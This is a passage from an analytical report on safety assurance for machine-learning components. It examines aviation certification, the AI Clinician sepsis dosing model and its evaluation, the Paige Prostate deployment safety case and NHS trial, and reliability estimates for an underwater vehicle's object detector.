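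No learned airborne component appears to have received final approval on any of these grounds. Collins Aerospace has come close with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins have agreed on what evidence would show that this level D function meets the rules, but that agreement is not approval of a finished product. The function is easier to check than a camera system because its outputs can be compared with those of a conventional algorithm that does the same job.

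Certification of Daedalean's traffic detector has taken longer than planned. Its partner Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, and Daedalean once expected certification at level C in 2023. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the expected date had moved to early 2025. In mid-2025, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri of *Vertical* magazine that the company had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA, but neither agency appears to have announced an approval.

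According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only components below levels A and B that are trained in advance on labelled examples. They wrote in 2025 that EASA expected its first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA (2026) described its guidance and research in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, but did not name any approved component.

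## Treatment advice for sepsis

Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician to recommend drug doses for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Its recommendations are much harder to check than the output of a network that looks for a sign in a picture of a runway, because doctors often disagree about the right dose.

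The system advises on intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little of either can leave the organs short of blood. Too much fluid builds up in the body and can also lead to organ failure, while excessive blood pressure increases the risk of bleeding and stroke. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined whether the system's advice avoids some of the most dangerous errors. The team, from Imperial and the University of York, included three of the system's creators.

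### Learning from doctors' past decisions

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, but it could not experiment on patients to find out which actions bring the most reward. It learned instead from the records of 17,083 adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays in Boston from 2001 to 2012. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* and *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describe the main steps:

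1. Software divides each patient's record into four-hour blocks and describes each block with 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results.
2. It assigns each block to one of 750 states, which are groups of similar blocks.
3. It sorts the doses that doctors gave into five levels for each drug, making 25 possible combinations.
4. Survival for 90 days earns a reward and death a penalty. For each state, the algorithm estimates which combination leads to the highest reward in the long run.

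The result is a policy, a rule that gives one treatment for each state.

### Why there is no answer key

Sepsis specialists have no agreed standard dose. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that a single blood pressure target does not suit all patients, and that doctors still debate how to balance fluids against vasopressors. In an experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), American critical care physicians working without AI chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same difficult case.

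A death may also come weeks after a long series of decisions, and it does not show which of them was wrong. Quicker measures can mislead. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) points out that treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can reduce survival.

Past records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received, so they cannot show which treatment would have been best. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that the accuracy of a treatment policy cannot be computed directly from these records. A requirement like SMIRK's 93% accuracy would therefore be meaningless here. Festor and colleagues instead specified some recommendations the system should not make.

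### Four unsafe scenarios

The team used expert opinion and published research to identify four hazards, two of underdosing and two of overdosing, then defined each by measurements in the database. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure in mm Hg. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
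|---|---|---|---|
| A. Low blood pressure left untreated | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B. Excessive blood pressure | Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C. Too little fluid in the circulation | Blood pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.9%) |
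| D. Fluid overload | Blood pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

Doctors have no clear cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated its comparison over a range of thresholds. The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe recommendations than the doctors in scenarios A, B and D (p < 0.05). The difference in scenario C was not statistically significant.

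The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward whenever a doctor's recorded decision matched one of the scenarios, and retrained the model. It chose the penalty's size by trial and error, looking for one large enough to change the policy.

| | Unsafe decisions | Share of 984,269 data points | Reduction compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18% | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 6.6% |
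| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% | 11.9% |

The doctors' decisions in the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total in the paper. Such a round difference looks more like a misprint than the result of counting some decisions under two scenarios.

### A penalty is not a prohibition

Festor and colleagues call the scenarios safety constraints and describe the decisions as "obviously" dangerous, yet the retrained system still recommends them 18,929 times. A penalty makes the learning algorithm less likely to choose an action but doesn't rule it out. One likely reason so many remain is that the policy recommends the same treatment for every patient in a state, even if only some of them have a blood pressure below the threshold. Since each scenario is a simple test on recorded measurements and a dose, ordinary software could block all of these recommendations before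 a doctor saw them, though someone would still have to decide what to recommend instead.

The reduction may also overstate the improvement in care. In scenario A, any dose of vasopressor avoids the penalty, and the retrained policy recommends more low doses. Festor and colleagues suggest that the policy may be correcting untreated low blood pressure, but the same change would appear if the algorithm had learned to recommend the smallest dose that avoids the penalty.

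The doctors' count is not a count of mistakes either. Untreated low blood pressure was more common in less ill patients, and doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. Some dying patients probably remained in the data despite the team's attempt to exclude them. Other patients may have needed unusual treatment, because doctors sometimes deliberately raise blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage. The AI Clinician could score better than the doctors on this measure partly because it lacked information they had.

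The significance tests treat the decisions as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the data cover the same 17,083 patients as the original study, each patient contributed about 58 data points, and one doctor's choice to tolerate low blood pressure overnight could count many times.

Measured against AMLAS, the study is strongest on requirements and model learning:

| AMLAS stage | Coverage in the study |
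|---|---|
| Scoping | Partial: clinical hazards, but little on how staff would use the system |
| Requirements | Largely covered, though with no tolerable rate of unsafe advice |
| Data | Left to the original AI Clinician paper |
| Model learning | Covered by the penalty, the retraining and the comparison of policies |
| Verification | Partial: the reported totals come from the training data |
| Deployment | Not covered |

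Festor and colleagues say that data management and field testing are missing. They also list hazards that a finished product would need to address, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

### Estimating what would have happened

Counting unsafe recommendations requires only the records and the four rules, but to support the claim that retraining did not harm performance, researchers must estimate how patients would have fared under treatment they did not receive, which is called off-policy evaluation.

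Festor and colleagues report a median value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. The retrained policy is expected to score somewhat lower than the original because its score includes the new penalties. But the values are implausible as predictions of survival. If survival scores 100 and death scores -100, as is common in this research, 99.5 means that almost nobody dies and 0 means that half the patients do. Komorowski and colleagues report an actual death rate of 22.5% in the original data.

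A common method of off-policy evaluation, importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done:

weight of a patient = product, over all decisions, of (probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment ÷ probability that doctors give it)

If the policy allows only one treatment in each state, a single disagreement with the clinicians gives the patient a weight of zero, which removes them from the estimate. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients remained in the estimate. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour blocks instead of 13.

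One version of the method ranked a policy of never giving either drug above both the doctors' policy and the learned one. The only patients who matched it had received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with. Another common check plots death rates against the gap between the recommended and actual doses. Death rates were lowest where the gap was zero, but Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for random treatment and for no treatment, so the curve does not by itself show that the learned policy is better.

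The learning process can also go wrong because very ill patients usually receive aggressive treatment and often die anyway. The data contained almost no records of such patients going untreated, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment might be better. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found the same bias against aggressive treatment.

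### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Three of the AI Clinician's creators co-authored that 2018 warning. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician itself on similar grounds. According to *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), they argued that the policy was sensitive to how its developers had divided patients into states, and that its apparent superiority over doctors was partly an artefact of the evaluation. They also found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored better than the doctors.

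Komorowski and colleagues replied that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients. They said this bias cannot explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave on average. They also objected that Jeter's team had built a different model, using only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Komorowski's team had restricted the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors used reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen its preferred treatment more than 5% of the time.

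The reply deals well with the suggestion that the AI Clinician scores highly by withholding drugs, but it does not show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI's advice were typical. A treatment used 5% of the time may be common enough to learn from, but if agreement were 5% at each of three decisions in a row, only one patient in 8,000 would match on all three. Komorowski and colleagues also simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the doctors' policy and predicted a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the real one. That match is weak evidence of what would happen under a different policy.

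They accept that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, and write that the system is "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), by other researchers, goes further and omits off-policy evaluation, because withholding treatment from critically ill patients could earn a very high score.

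The effective sample can be small even in large datasets. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample of 93.6 patients out of 44,894 in a stroke registry. Good average scores can also hide poor advice where doctors most need help. Sivaraman and colleagues evaluated a different sepsis model on 6,928 patients. It scored significantly better than the doctors overall, but its estimated advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

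### Do doctors notice unsafe advice?

The AI Clinician only advises, so a doctor could reject a dangerous dose. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients and received unsafe advice for two of them. After seeing the advice, they said whether they would stop a machine from administering the recommended treatment.

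The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases in which the physician only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In one of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried to change each physician's mind, and two junior doctors accepted the dangerous dose.

These conditions probably made unsafe advice easier to catch than it would be on a real ward. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe ones extreme. The physicians had no time pressure, and a third of the advice they saw was unsafe. If unsafe advice were as rare as in the retrospective study (about 2% of data points), physicians might check recommendations less carefully.

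Explanations did not clearly help. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the gaze of 19 physicians in the simulation. The physicians paid more attention to unsafe advice than to safe advice, but did not look significantly more at the explanations beside it. The sample was too small to rule out a difference.

The safe advice that doctors rejected also matters, because a system that improves on current practice must sometimes recommend treatment they would not have chosen. A doctor who blocks every surprising dose will block some of the improvements.

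Sivaraman and colleagues studied this problem with 228 physicians and six complex cases, and had five specialists rate every possible treatment. Always following the AI's single recommendation would have produced a top-rated choice in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation made top-rated choices in 56.3% of decisions, often by adjusting poor advice instead of accepting it. Physicians without AI made top-rated choices in 47.1%, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not establish that having the AI improved physicians' decisions.

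According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the AI Clinician's developers first showed its advice on batches of patient data to off-duty clinicians. They then planned to run it in real time at the bedside in four British intensive care units. A registry listing, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, gives the planned completion date as June 2023 and the study's status as unknown.

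## Prostate cancer detection in use in English hospitals

The Paige Prostate Suite, unlike the AI Clinician, is a commercial product that doctors already use on patients. It helps pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, find and grade prostate cancer. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety argument for using the approved product as it is in one English hospital. The team came from the University of York, Oxford's university and hospitals, and Paige.

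For a biopsy, a doctor takes several thin cores of tissue from the prostate. The laboratory slices and stains the cores, mounts the slices on glass and scans them. The suite's detection module labels each scanned slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the point most likely to be cancer and can show a tissue map with everything it classifies as benign faded out. A separate module grades and measures the cancer. Pathologists can express the grade as a Grade Group from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most aggressive.

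Paige trained the detection module on slides labelled only as cancer or benign, using the diagnosis in each pathology report. This saved people from outlining tumours by hand, but no training label marked where a tumour ended.

### What the regulators approved

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the detection module in 2021, but only as a second read. According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, the pathologist must examine the whole slide and decide on a diagnosis before seeing the module's output. That version marks a single point and gives no help with grading or measuring. British and European regulatory marks cover more:

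| Function | United States | UK and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Detection as a second read | Approved | Approved |
| Detection as a concurrent read, with results available from the start | Not approved | Approved |
| Tissue map | Not in the approved version | Approved |
| Grading and measuring | Not approved | Approved |

The FDA relied on a study in which 16 pathologists examined 527 slides with and without the software. The software raised their detection rate on cancerous slides by an average of 7.3 percentage points and did not significantly change their results on benign slides. The study did not test the effect on a patient's final diagnosis, which usually depends on several biopsies. The FDA accepted that the software would sometimes be wrong and named the pathologist's own evaluation as a safeguard.

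The English hospitals moved to concurrent reading, so pathologists no longer had to form their own opinion before seeing the software's output. The hospitals' approval allows this, but concurrent reading removes a step that helped to keep the pathologist's judgement independent in the American workflow.

### From workflow to hazards

Jia and colleagues began by mapping the clinical workflow, from taking the biopsy to sending out the diagnosis. In the hospital they describe, the software analyses the slides in the background, and its results stay hidden until the pathologist clicks an "AI button". They also mapped how data move between the hospital's computer systems and Paige.

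They then searched both maps for deviations using SHARD, a method that applies five guidewords to each flow of information: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. Omission, for example, suggests a missed cancer, and commission suggests a false positive. The team found no meaningful hazard for "early". The other guidewords produced eight hazards, which specialists in medicine, AI and safety rated together:

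| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1. The software misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H2. It flags a benign slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H3. It flags a cancerous slide but marks a benign point | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| H4. The tissue map shows too little of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H5. The tissue map also includes benign tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
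| H6. The tissue map shows only benign tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H7. The grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| H8. The results arrive late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

A low probability means the hazard is rare or remote, a medium probability means it can happen but not frequently, and a high probability means it happens often. Significant severity means death or permanent harm. The team found no major risks, which it would have had to mitigate.

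Some causes of these hazards come only from how a hospital installs the software. This hospital did not want Paige to have patients' identities, so its systems remove them before sending the slides and match the results to patients afterwards. A matching error could show a pathologist another patient's results, so the hospital's IT staff created a link for each patient that opens only that patient's results. Jia and colleagues judged that removing the identities and adding the link left the overall risk unchanged.

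They conclude that they found new hazards that developers cannot identify before deployment. The matching problem is a good example, because it arose from one hospital's privacy requirement and the other two sites connected the software differently. The claim is weaker for H4 to H7, which are specific forms of a general hazard Paige had already recorded, "false quantification and/or grading for cancer". Paige could have foreseen H4, H5 and H6 in particular, because Paige itself had added the tissue map to the British and European version.

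### One hazard from start to finish

Jia and colleagues identified a hazard, H4, in which the software correctly flags a slide as cancerous but its tissue map leaves out part of the tumour. They found it by applying the guideword "incorrect" to the software's output, and they mention broken or incomplete tissue cores as one possible cause.

The next step in their method is a bow-tie diagram. It puts the hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Controls on the left make the event less likely, and controls on the right limit the harm once it has happened. They published a diagram only for H3, but their hazard table and account of the workflow supply the contents of one for H4:

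| Part of the bow-tie | Incomplete tissue map |
|---|---|
| Cause | The detection module leaves part of the tumour off the map |
| Controls before the event | Paige's testing, tuning and validation of the module |
| Event | The pathologist sees a correct flag with an incomplete map |
| Controls after the event | Training about this failure; an instruction that the pathologist makes the final decision |
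| Possible consequence | The pathologist underestimates the cancer |

Both controls on the right depend on the pathologist. For H3, the tissue map is an additional safeguard because it may show the cancer even when the marked point is wrong, but it can't do this for H4, where the fault is in the map itself. The training is supposed to tell pathologists how often maps are incomplete, but Jia and colleagues give no figure.

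The software calculates the tumour's length and its mix of cancer patterns from the map, so an incomplete map can make both wrong. Tumour length has a limited influence on treatment, which fits the "minor" severity rating. But if the missing part is the most aggressive, the grade could also be too low, and the team rates a wrong grade as moderately severe. The overall risk would still be minor if incomplete maps are rare, but nobody has published how often they occur.

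In the final step, the team wrote the argument in GSN. The branch that covers H4 runs as follows:

- Top claim: the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deploying the suite.
- Narrower claim: it controls the risks from outputs that are partly incorrect (H3 to H7).
- Lowest claim: model testing, validation, user instructions and training control the causes of those errors.
- Evidence: to be developed.

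The five lowest-level claims in the published argument are all marked "to be developed". Jia and colleagues expect the evidence for them to come from the wider evaluation of the software and from the hospital's clinical safety team. They have therefore published a detailed hazard analysis and the outline of a safety case, but not the results that would complete the case.

### How much depends on the pathologist

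The instruction that pathologists make the final decision is a control for hazards H1 to H7. For H8, pathologists can report without AI. These controls work only if pathologists notice when the software is wrong.

Jia and colleagues give three examples from the hospital in which a pathologist noticed a problem with the software's output. In one, the software flagged a benign slide from a patient who had cancer elsewhere. In another, it marked a benign point beside a tumour 0.6 mm long, although the tissue map showed the tumour. In the last, the pathologist judged a cancer to be less aggressive than the software had. None of the three involves an incomplete tissue map. The examples show that the hazards are real and that pathologists catch some of them, but not how many errors pathologists miss, because nobody would have recorded those.

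In one case from an earlier study, the safeguard failed. A pathologist correctly diagnosed cancer on a slide, then changed the diagnosis to benign after seeing that the software, which had correctly flagged the slide, had marked a benign point on it. Paige has since added the tissue map, and Jia and colleagues rate the severity of H3 as negligible because pathologists in the hospital have still found the cancer. But they also say their risk ratings apply before any clinician intervenes, whereas the H3 rating assumes that the clinician will correct the error.

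The safety case acknowledges that it could not fully evaluate how well pathologists and the software work together, and it warns that pathologists may check less carefully as they come to trust the software. The AI button gives pathologists a chance to form their own opinion first, but they can click it before looking at the slide.

Much of the remaining work is monitoring, which Jia and colleagues leave for the future. They propose checking for changes in the incoming slides, recording how often each hazard occurs, logging why pathologists disagree with the software, and regularly auditing the diagnoses made by both.

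### The trial in three hospitals

In 2021 NICE, which advises the NHS on new treatments and technology, rated the evidence for Paige Prostate as low to moderate and called for UK studies, according to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*. ARTICULATE PRO, the project that produced the safety case, ran such a study at NHS trusts in Oxford, Bristol and Coventry. Browning, Colling and colleagues published the results in May 2026 in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, and the university announced them in July under the title *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis*.

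The study covered 1,613 cases, of which pathologists read 1,049 with AI. A case is one patient's set of biopsies, with eight or nine slides on average. The study had four phases:

1. Pathologists reported 564 cases without AI.
2. They practised using the software on 48 cases.
3. They recorded a diagnosis for each case, then looked at the software's results. Certain disagreements required either extra staining or another pathologist's opinion. This phase provided 386 cases for analysis, all from two hospitals, because the third found the process too slow.
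4. They reported 604 cases with the software's results available throughout.

In the third phase, 21 of the 386 reports changed (5.4%). The changes included 19 grades and two diagnoses. Local panels of specialists judged that five of the changes (1.3%) could have affected treatment:

- A case first called benign became a Grade Group 1 cancer, and the patient went on to active surveillance, which means monitoring the cancer instead of treating it immediately.
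- Another benign case became suspicious but inconclusive, so doctors would be quicker to take another biopsy.
- One cancer moved from Grade Group 2 to 3, which ruled out active surveillance.
- One moved from Grade Group 3 to 4, which made treatment more likely than watchful waiting.
- One moved from Grade Group 3 to 2, which made active surveillance possible, although the patient chose treatment.

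Browning and colleagues describe these results as improvements in accuracy, but the study measured changes and had no independent reference diagnosis to show which version was right. Only five cases had changes that could affect treatment, so the true rate of such changes might be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3%.

The second opinions, as well as the software, contributed to the changes. In 18 of the 19 regraded cases, the final grade was the one given in the second opinion, while it matched the software's grade in only nine. In two of the other ten, the pathologist had chosen Grade Group 3 and the software 4, but the final grade was 2. The software was useful for selecting cases to check, but second opinions on cases chosen another way might also have changed some grades. The study had no comparison group to test this.

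### Comparing the results with the risk ratings

Jia and colleagues lacked operational data, so they rated probabilities by judgement. ARTICULATE PRO provides figures for several hazards, and some suggest the ratings were too low. The figures for missed cancers and false positives combine the third and fourth phases, while the figure for grades comes from the third.

| Hazard | Rated probability | Result in ARTICULATE PRO |
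|---|---|---|
| H1. Missed cancer | Low | No flag in 17 of 798 cases with a final diagnosis of cancer or suspicious tissue; two of the 17 were definite cancers |
| H2. False positive | Low | At least one flag in 35 of 192 benign cases |
| H3 to H6. Wrong point or tissue map | Low or medium | No error rates reported |
| H7. Different grade | Medium | Different Grade Group in 114 of 281 cancers |
| H8. Late results | Low | 14 cases excluded because of problems with the AI platform, but no systematic record of technical faults |

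The software's Grade Group differed from the pathologist's in 41% of cancers. Even without the 18 cases that differed only between groups 4 and 5, which rarely affects treatment, the grades differed in about a third. These rates are hard to reconcile with the team's rating of hazard H7 as something that "can happen but not frequently". A different grade is not necessarily wrong, since pathologists often disagree with each other too, but the team defined H7 as a difference in grade, so these cases count. If the team changed the probability to high, its own rules would make H7 a major risk that it must mitigate.

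False positives raise a similar problem. At the average number of slides per case, 35 flagged cases means the software flagged at least 2% of benign slides. In the FDA's test of the software alone, the figure was 6%. Raising the probability of H2 from low to medium would also make H2 a major risk. The team counts the chance of a false flag, not the chance that a pathologist accepts it, so the pathologist's skill cannot justify the lower rating.

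The figures for missed cancers look better, but they leave out any cancer that both the software and the pathologist missed. Browning and colleagues compared the software with the final diagnosis, which the pathologist made after having access to the software's results, so such a case counted as a success for the software.

This matters most when the software flags nothing. In the third phase, 11 of the 54 unflagged cases were cancerous or suspicious. Pathologists nevertheless ranked support for a benign diagnosis as the software's most useful function, and all eight who completed the final survey were confident that most unflagged cases would be benign. *Independent real-world application of a clinical-grade automated prostate cancer detection system* had earlier reported no missed cancers at the patient level in a test on 100 patients.

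Pathologists agreed with the software more often in the fourth phase, when they could see its results from the start. The share of benign cases with a false flag fell from 34% to 10%. Browning and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the small number of benign cases. They say the confidence intervals are "not so dissimilar", but at the hospital with the most cases the intervals do not overlap. The cases may have differed between the phases, or pathologists may have become more inclined to agree with the software. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

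### Errors that the software might introduce

To measure the errors the software introduces, researchers would need to find cases in which a pathologist was right before seeing its results and wrong afterwards. In the third phase, they recorded both opinions but had no independent diagnosis to compare them with. In the fourth phase, which is closest to normal use, pathologists recorded their opinions only after the software's results were available. The researchers also did not follow patients to learn whether cancers had been missed.

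Even if the reference diagnosis had been perfect and the software had introduced no errors in 386 cases, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 0.8% at 95% confidence. That is more than half the rate of changes that might affect treatment.

Browning and colleagues compared diagnoses before and after AI was introduced and found no significant change in the proportions of benign, suspicious and cancerous cases or in the spread of grades. This is evidence against a large shift in diagnosis, but the comparison could not reveal a few missed cancers offset by a few false positives.

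Pathologists also ordered immunohistochemistry less often when they used the software. This extra staining helps to distinguish cancer from benign tissue, and the safety case lists it as a control for both missed cancers and false positives. Across the three hospitals, the share of cases with a request fell from 36% without AI to 21% with it. Browning and colleagues suggest that the software made pathologists more certain, and they count the reduction as a benefit. It is a benefit if the tests were unnecessary, but the researchers did not check whether any of the omitted tests would have changed a diagnosis.

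In one of the five changes that could have affected treatment, the pathologist had seen the tiny area of cancer, thought it was probably benign, and was considering extra staining. Because the software would check the slide next, the pathologist recorded the case as benign and expected the software to flag the area if it needed staining. The software flagged it, and the staining led to a diagnosis of cancer. The study counts this as a change due to AI, but without the software the pathologist might have ordered the stain anyway. If the software had missed the area, the pathologist's reliance on it could have contributed to a missed cancer.

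The trial therefore supports the claim that hospitals can run the software without obvious disruption. Reports were also ready 30 hours sooner on average at one hospital, though the other two had no significant improvement. The trial does not complete the safety case. Jia and colleagues rely on the wider evaluation for evidence, and Browning and colleagues refer readers to the safety case for safety considerations, but neither paper reports how often pathologists accept the software's mistakes.

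### The NHS rules

*Clinical Risk Management* (NHS England, 2018), a standard known as DCB0160, requires English hospitals to have their own safety case. It applies to organisations that deploy health IT systems, and the 2018 version extended it to medical devices. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers.

The standard has less legal force than its requirements suggest. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions. Parliament has since changed the law so that future versions can require compliance, including from IT suppliers. The review also acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately cover AI, and participants in its focus groups consistently said that the arrangements for checking compliance were insufficient. A public consultation on changes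 closed on 11 September 2026.

The NHS has also published a supplement to AMLAS, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023), which addresses several of the problems in the Paige case. It tells manufacturers to involve clinicians in finding hazards and to consider safety requirements for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They should also set a requirement for data drift, which occurs when the patients or images in use begin to differ from those in the training data.

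According to the supplement, manufacturers and hospitals must agree who will monitor the system and who will manage changes to it, because the manufacturer will not always be on site. Jia and colleagues discuss drift and excessive trust, but they set no limit on how far performance may fall or how often pathologists may accept a wrong result before the hospital must act.

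## Object recognition on an underwater vehicle for defence

In the prostate cancer case, specialists rated the probability of each hazard by judgement, and trial results later suggested that some ratings were too low. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose a way to calculate such a probability for a learned component. They tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects with a camera and a neural network.

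The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded the work through a project on safety arguments for underwater vehicles, and two of the nine authors worked at Dstl. According to a notice in the paper, it should not be treated as the Ministry of Defence's view or policy. The vehicle's mission is civil. It follows a route, inspects equipment such as pipelines and wind-farm cables, and docks itself.

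The vehicle is a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater robot. It uses YOLOv3, an earlier network from the same family as the one in SMIRK. The team trained it to recognise six kinds of object, including pipes, oil barrels and the docking cage, on images collected in a large simulated pool. They ran the missions in a simulation of their laboratory's wave tank.

### From a hazard to a fault tree

The team first listed what a successful mission requires. The vehicle must recognise every asset it has to inspect, avoid collisions, keep a safe distance from assets and dock reliably.

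They then looked for hazards with HAZOP (Hazard and Operability Study), a method from the chemical industry. Like SHARD in the hospital case, it relies on guide words. For the flow from object detection to path planning, "wrong value" leads to the following entry:

- Cause: the network misclassifies an object.
- Consequences: erratic navigation, an unsafe distance from an asset, a collision or a failed inspection.
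- Mitigations: acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for recognising critical objects, and keeping further away when uncertain.

Next, the team arranged causes and consequences in a fault tree. The unwanted event is at the top, with its possible causes below. An AND gate means all the causes beneath it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The published tree shows a path from a misclassified asset up to the loss of a safe distance, but omits several branches.

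Engineers can combine the probabilities of the causes in such a tree to get the probability of the top event, or they can start with a tolerable probability for the top event and divide it among the causes. The second calculation sets the target for the learned component.

The paper has no numbers for this step, so here is an invented example. Suppose the vehicle may lose its safe distance in one of every 1,000 encounters with an asset, and engineers allow half of that risk to come from misclassification. If acoustic guidance fails to correct one misclassification in 100, the network may misclassify 5% of assets:

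0.05 × 0.01 + 0.0005 (all other causes) = 0.001

The answer depends heavily on the guidance. If it failed after one misclassification in ten, the network's limit would fall to 0.5%.

Dong and colleagues do not set a target for the real tree. They suggest requiring the vehicle to be as safe as the human divers and remote operators who do the job now, but acknowledge that there may be too little data on how safely those people work, and urge the industry to collect it. Without a target, a reader cannot tell whether a failure rate calculated for the network is low enough.

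### The reliability calculation

The method estimates the probability of misclassifying an input drawn at random from the operational profile, which is the expected pattern of use. For object detection, an input is the first image in which an object becomes visible, so that the team can treat inputs as independent. The calculation gives one average for the whole profile, whereas TaxiNet's monitor estimates risk from moment to moment.

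The team divides all possible inputs into small cells that do not overlap, and calculates:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

- λ is the overall probability of misclassification.
- m is the number of cells.
- Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i.
- λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from cell i.

Here is an invented example with only three cells:

| Cell | Probability in use (Opᵢ) | Error rate (λᵢ) | Product |
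|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Partly hidden object | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| Murky water | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Total | 1.00 | | λ = 0.032 |

The network misclassifies 3.2% of inputs, which meets the 5% limit from the fault tree example. Murky water is rare but accounts for almost half of the errors. If the vehicle moves to a site where 20% of inputs come from murky water and 55% from clear views, the misclassification rate λ rises to 7.6% and the same network no longer meets the limit.

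Real cells are much smaller than these, because all the inputs in a cell must have the same correct label for testers to tell which answers are wrong. Dong and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that images of different kinds of object are always at least a certain distance apart, measured by how much their pixels differ. They estimate this distance from the existing data and make the cells smaller than that.

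If a cell contains labelled examples, the team gives it their label. If those labels conflict, the team cautiously counts the whole cell as an error. Most cells contain no examples. For these, the team runs the model on random inputs from the cell and treats the most common prediction as correct.

That last rule can hide the worst failures. If a model is wrong about every input in an empty cell, its most common answer is also wrong, and the cell's estimated error rate is zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption if the model performs very poorly in some regions, and suggest finding those regions or paying people to label more cells.

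### Results on simple data

The team first tested the method on points in a square, where they could examine every cell. Two of the three data sets had 62,500 cells and the third had 250,000.

| Data set | Ordinary test error | Estimated λ | Published upper bound (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

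These results should worry anyone who wants to use the bound in a safety case. If the test points come from the operational profile, the ordinary test error is also an estimate of λ, yet on the sparse data it is almost ten times higher than the new estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change a model's answer. The rule for empty cells could also contribute, since a robust model that is wrong about a cell tends to be wrong throughout it.

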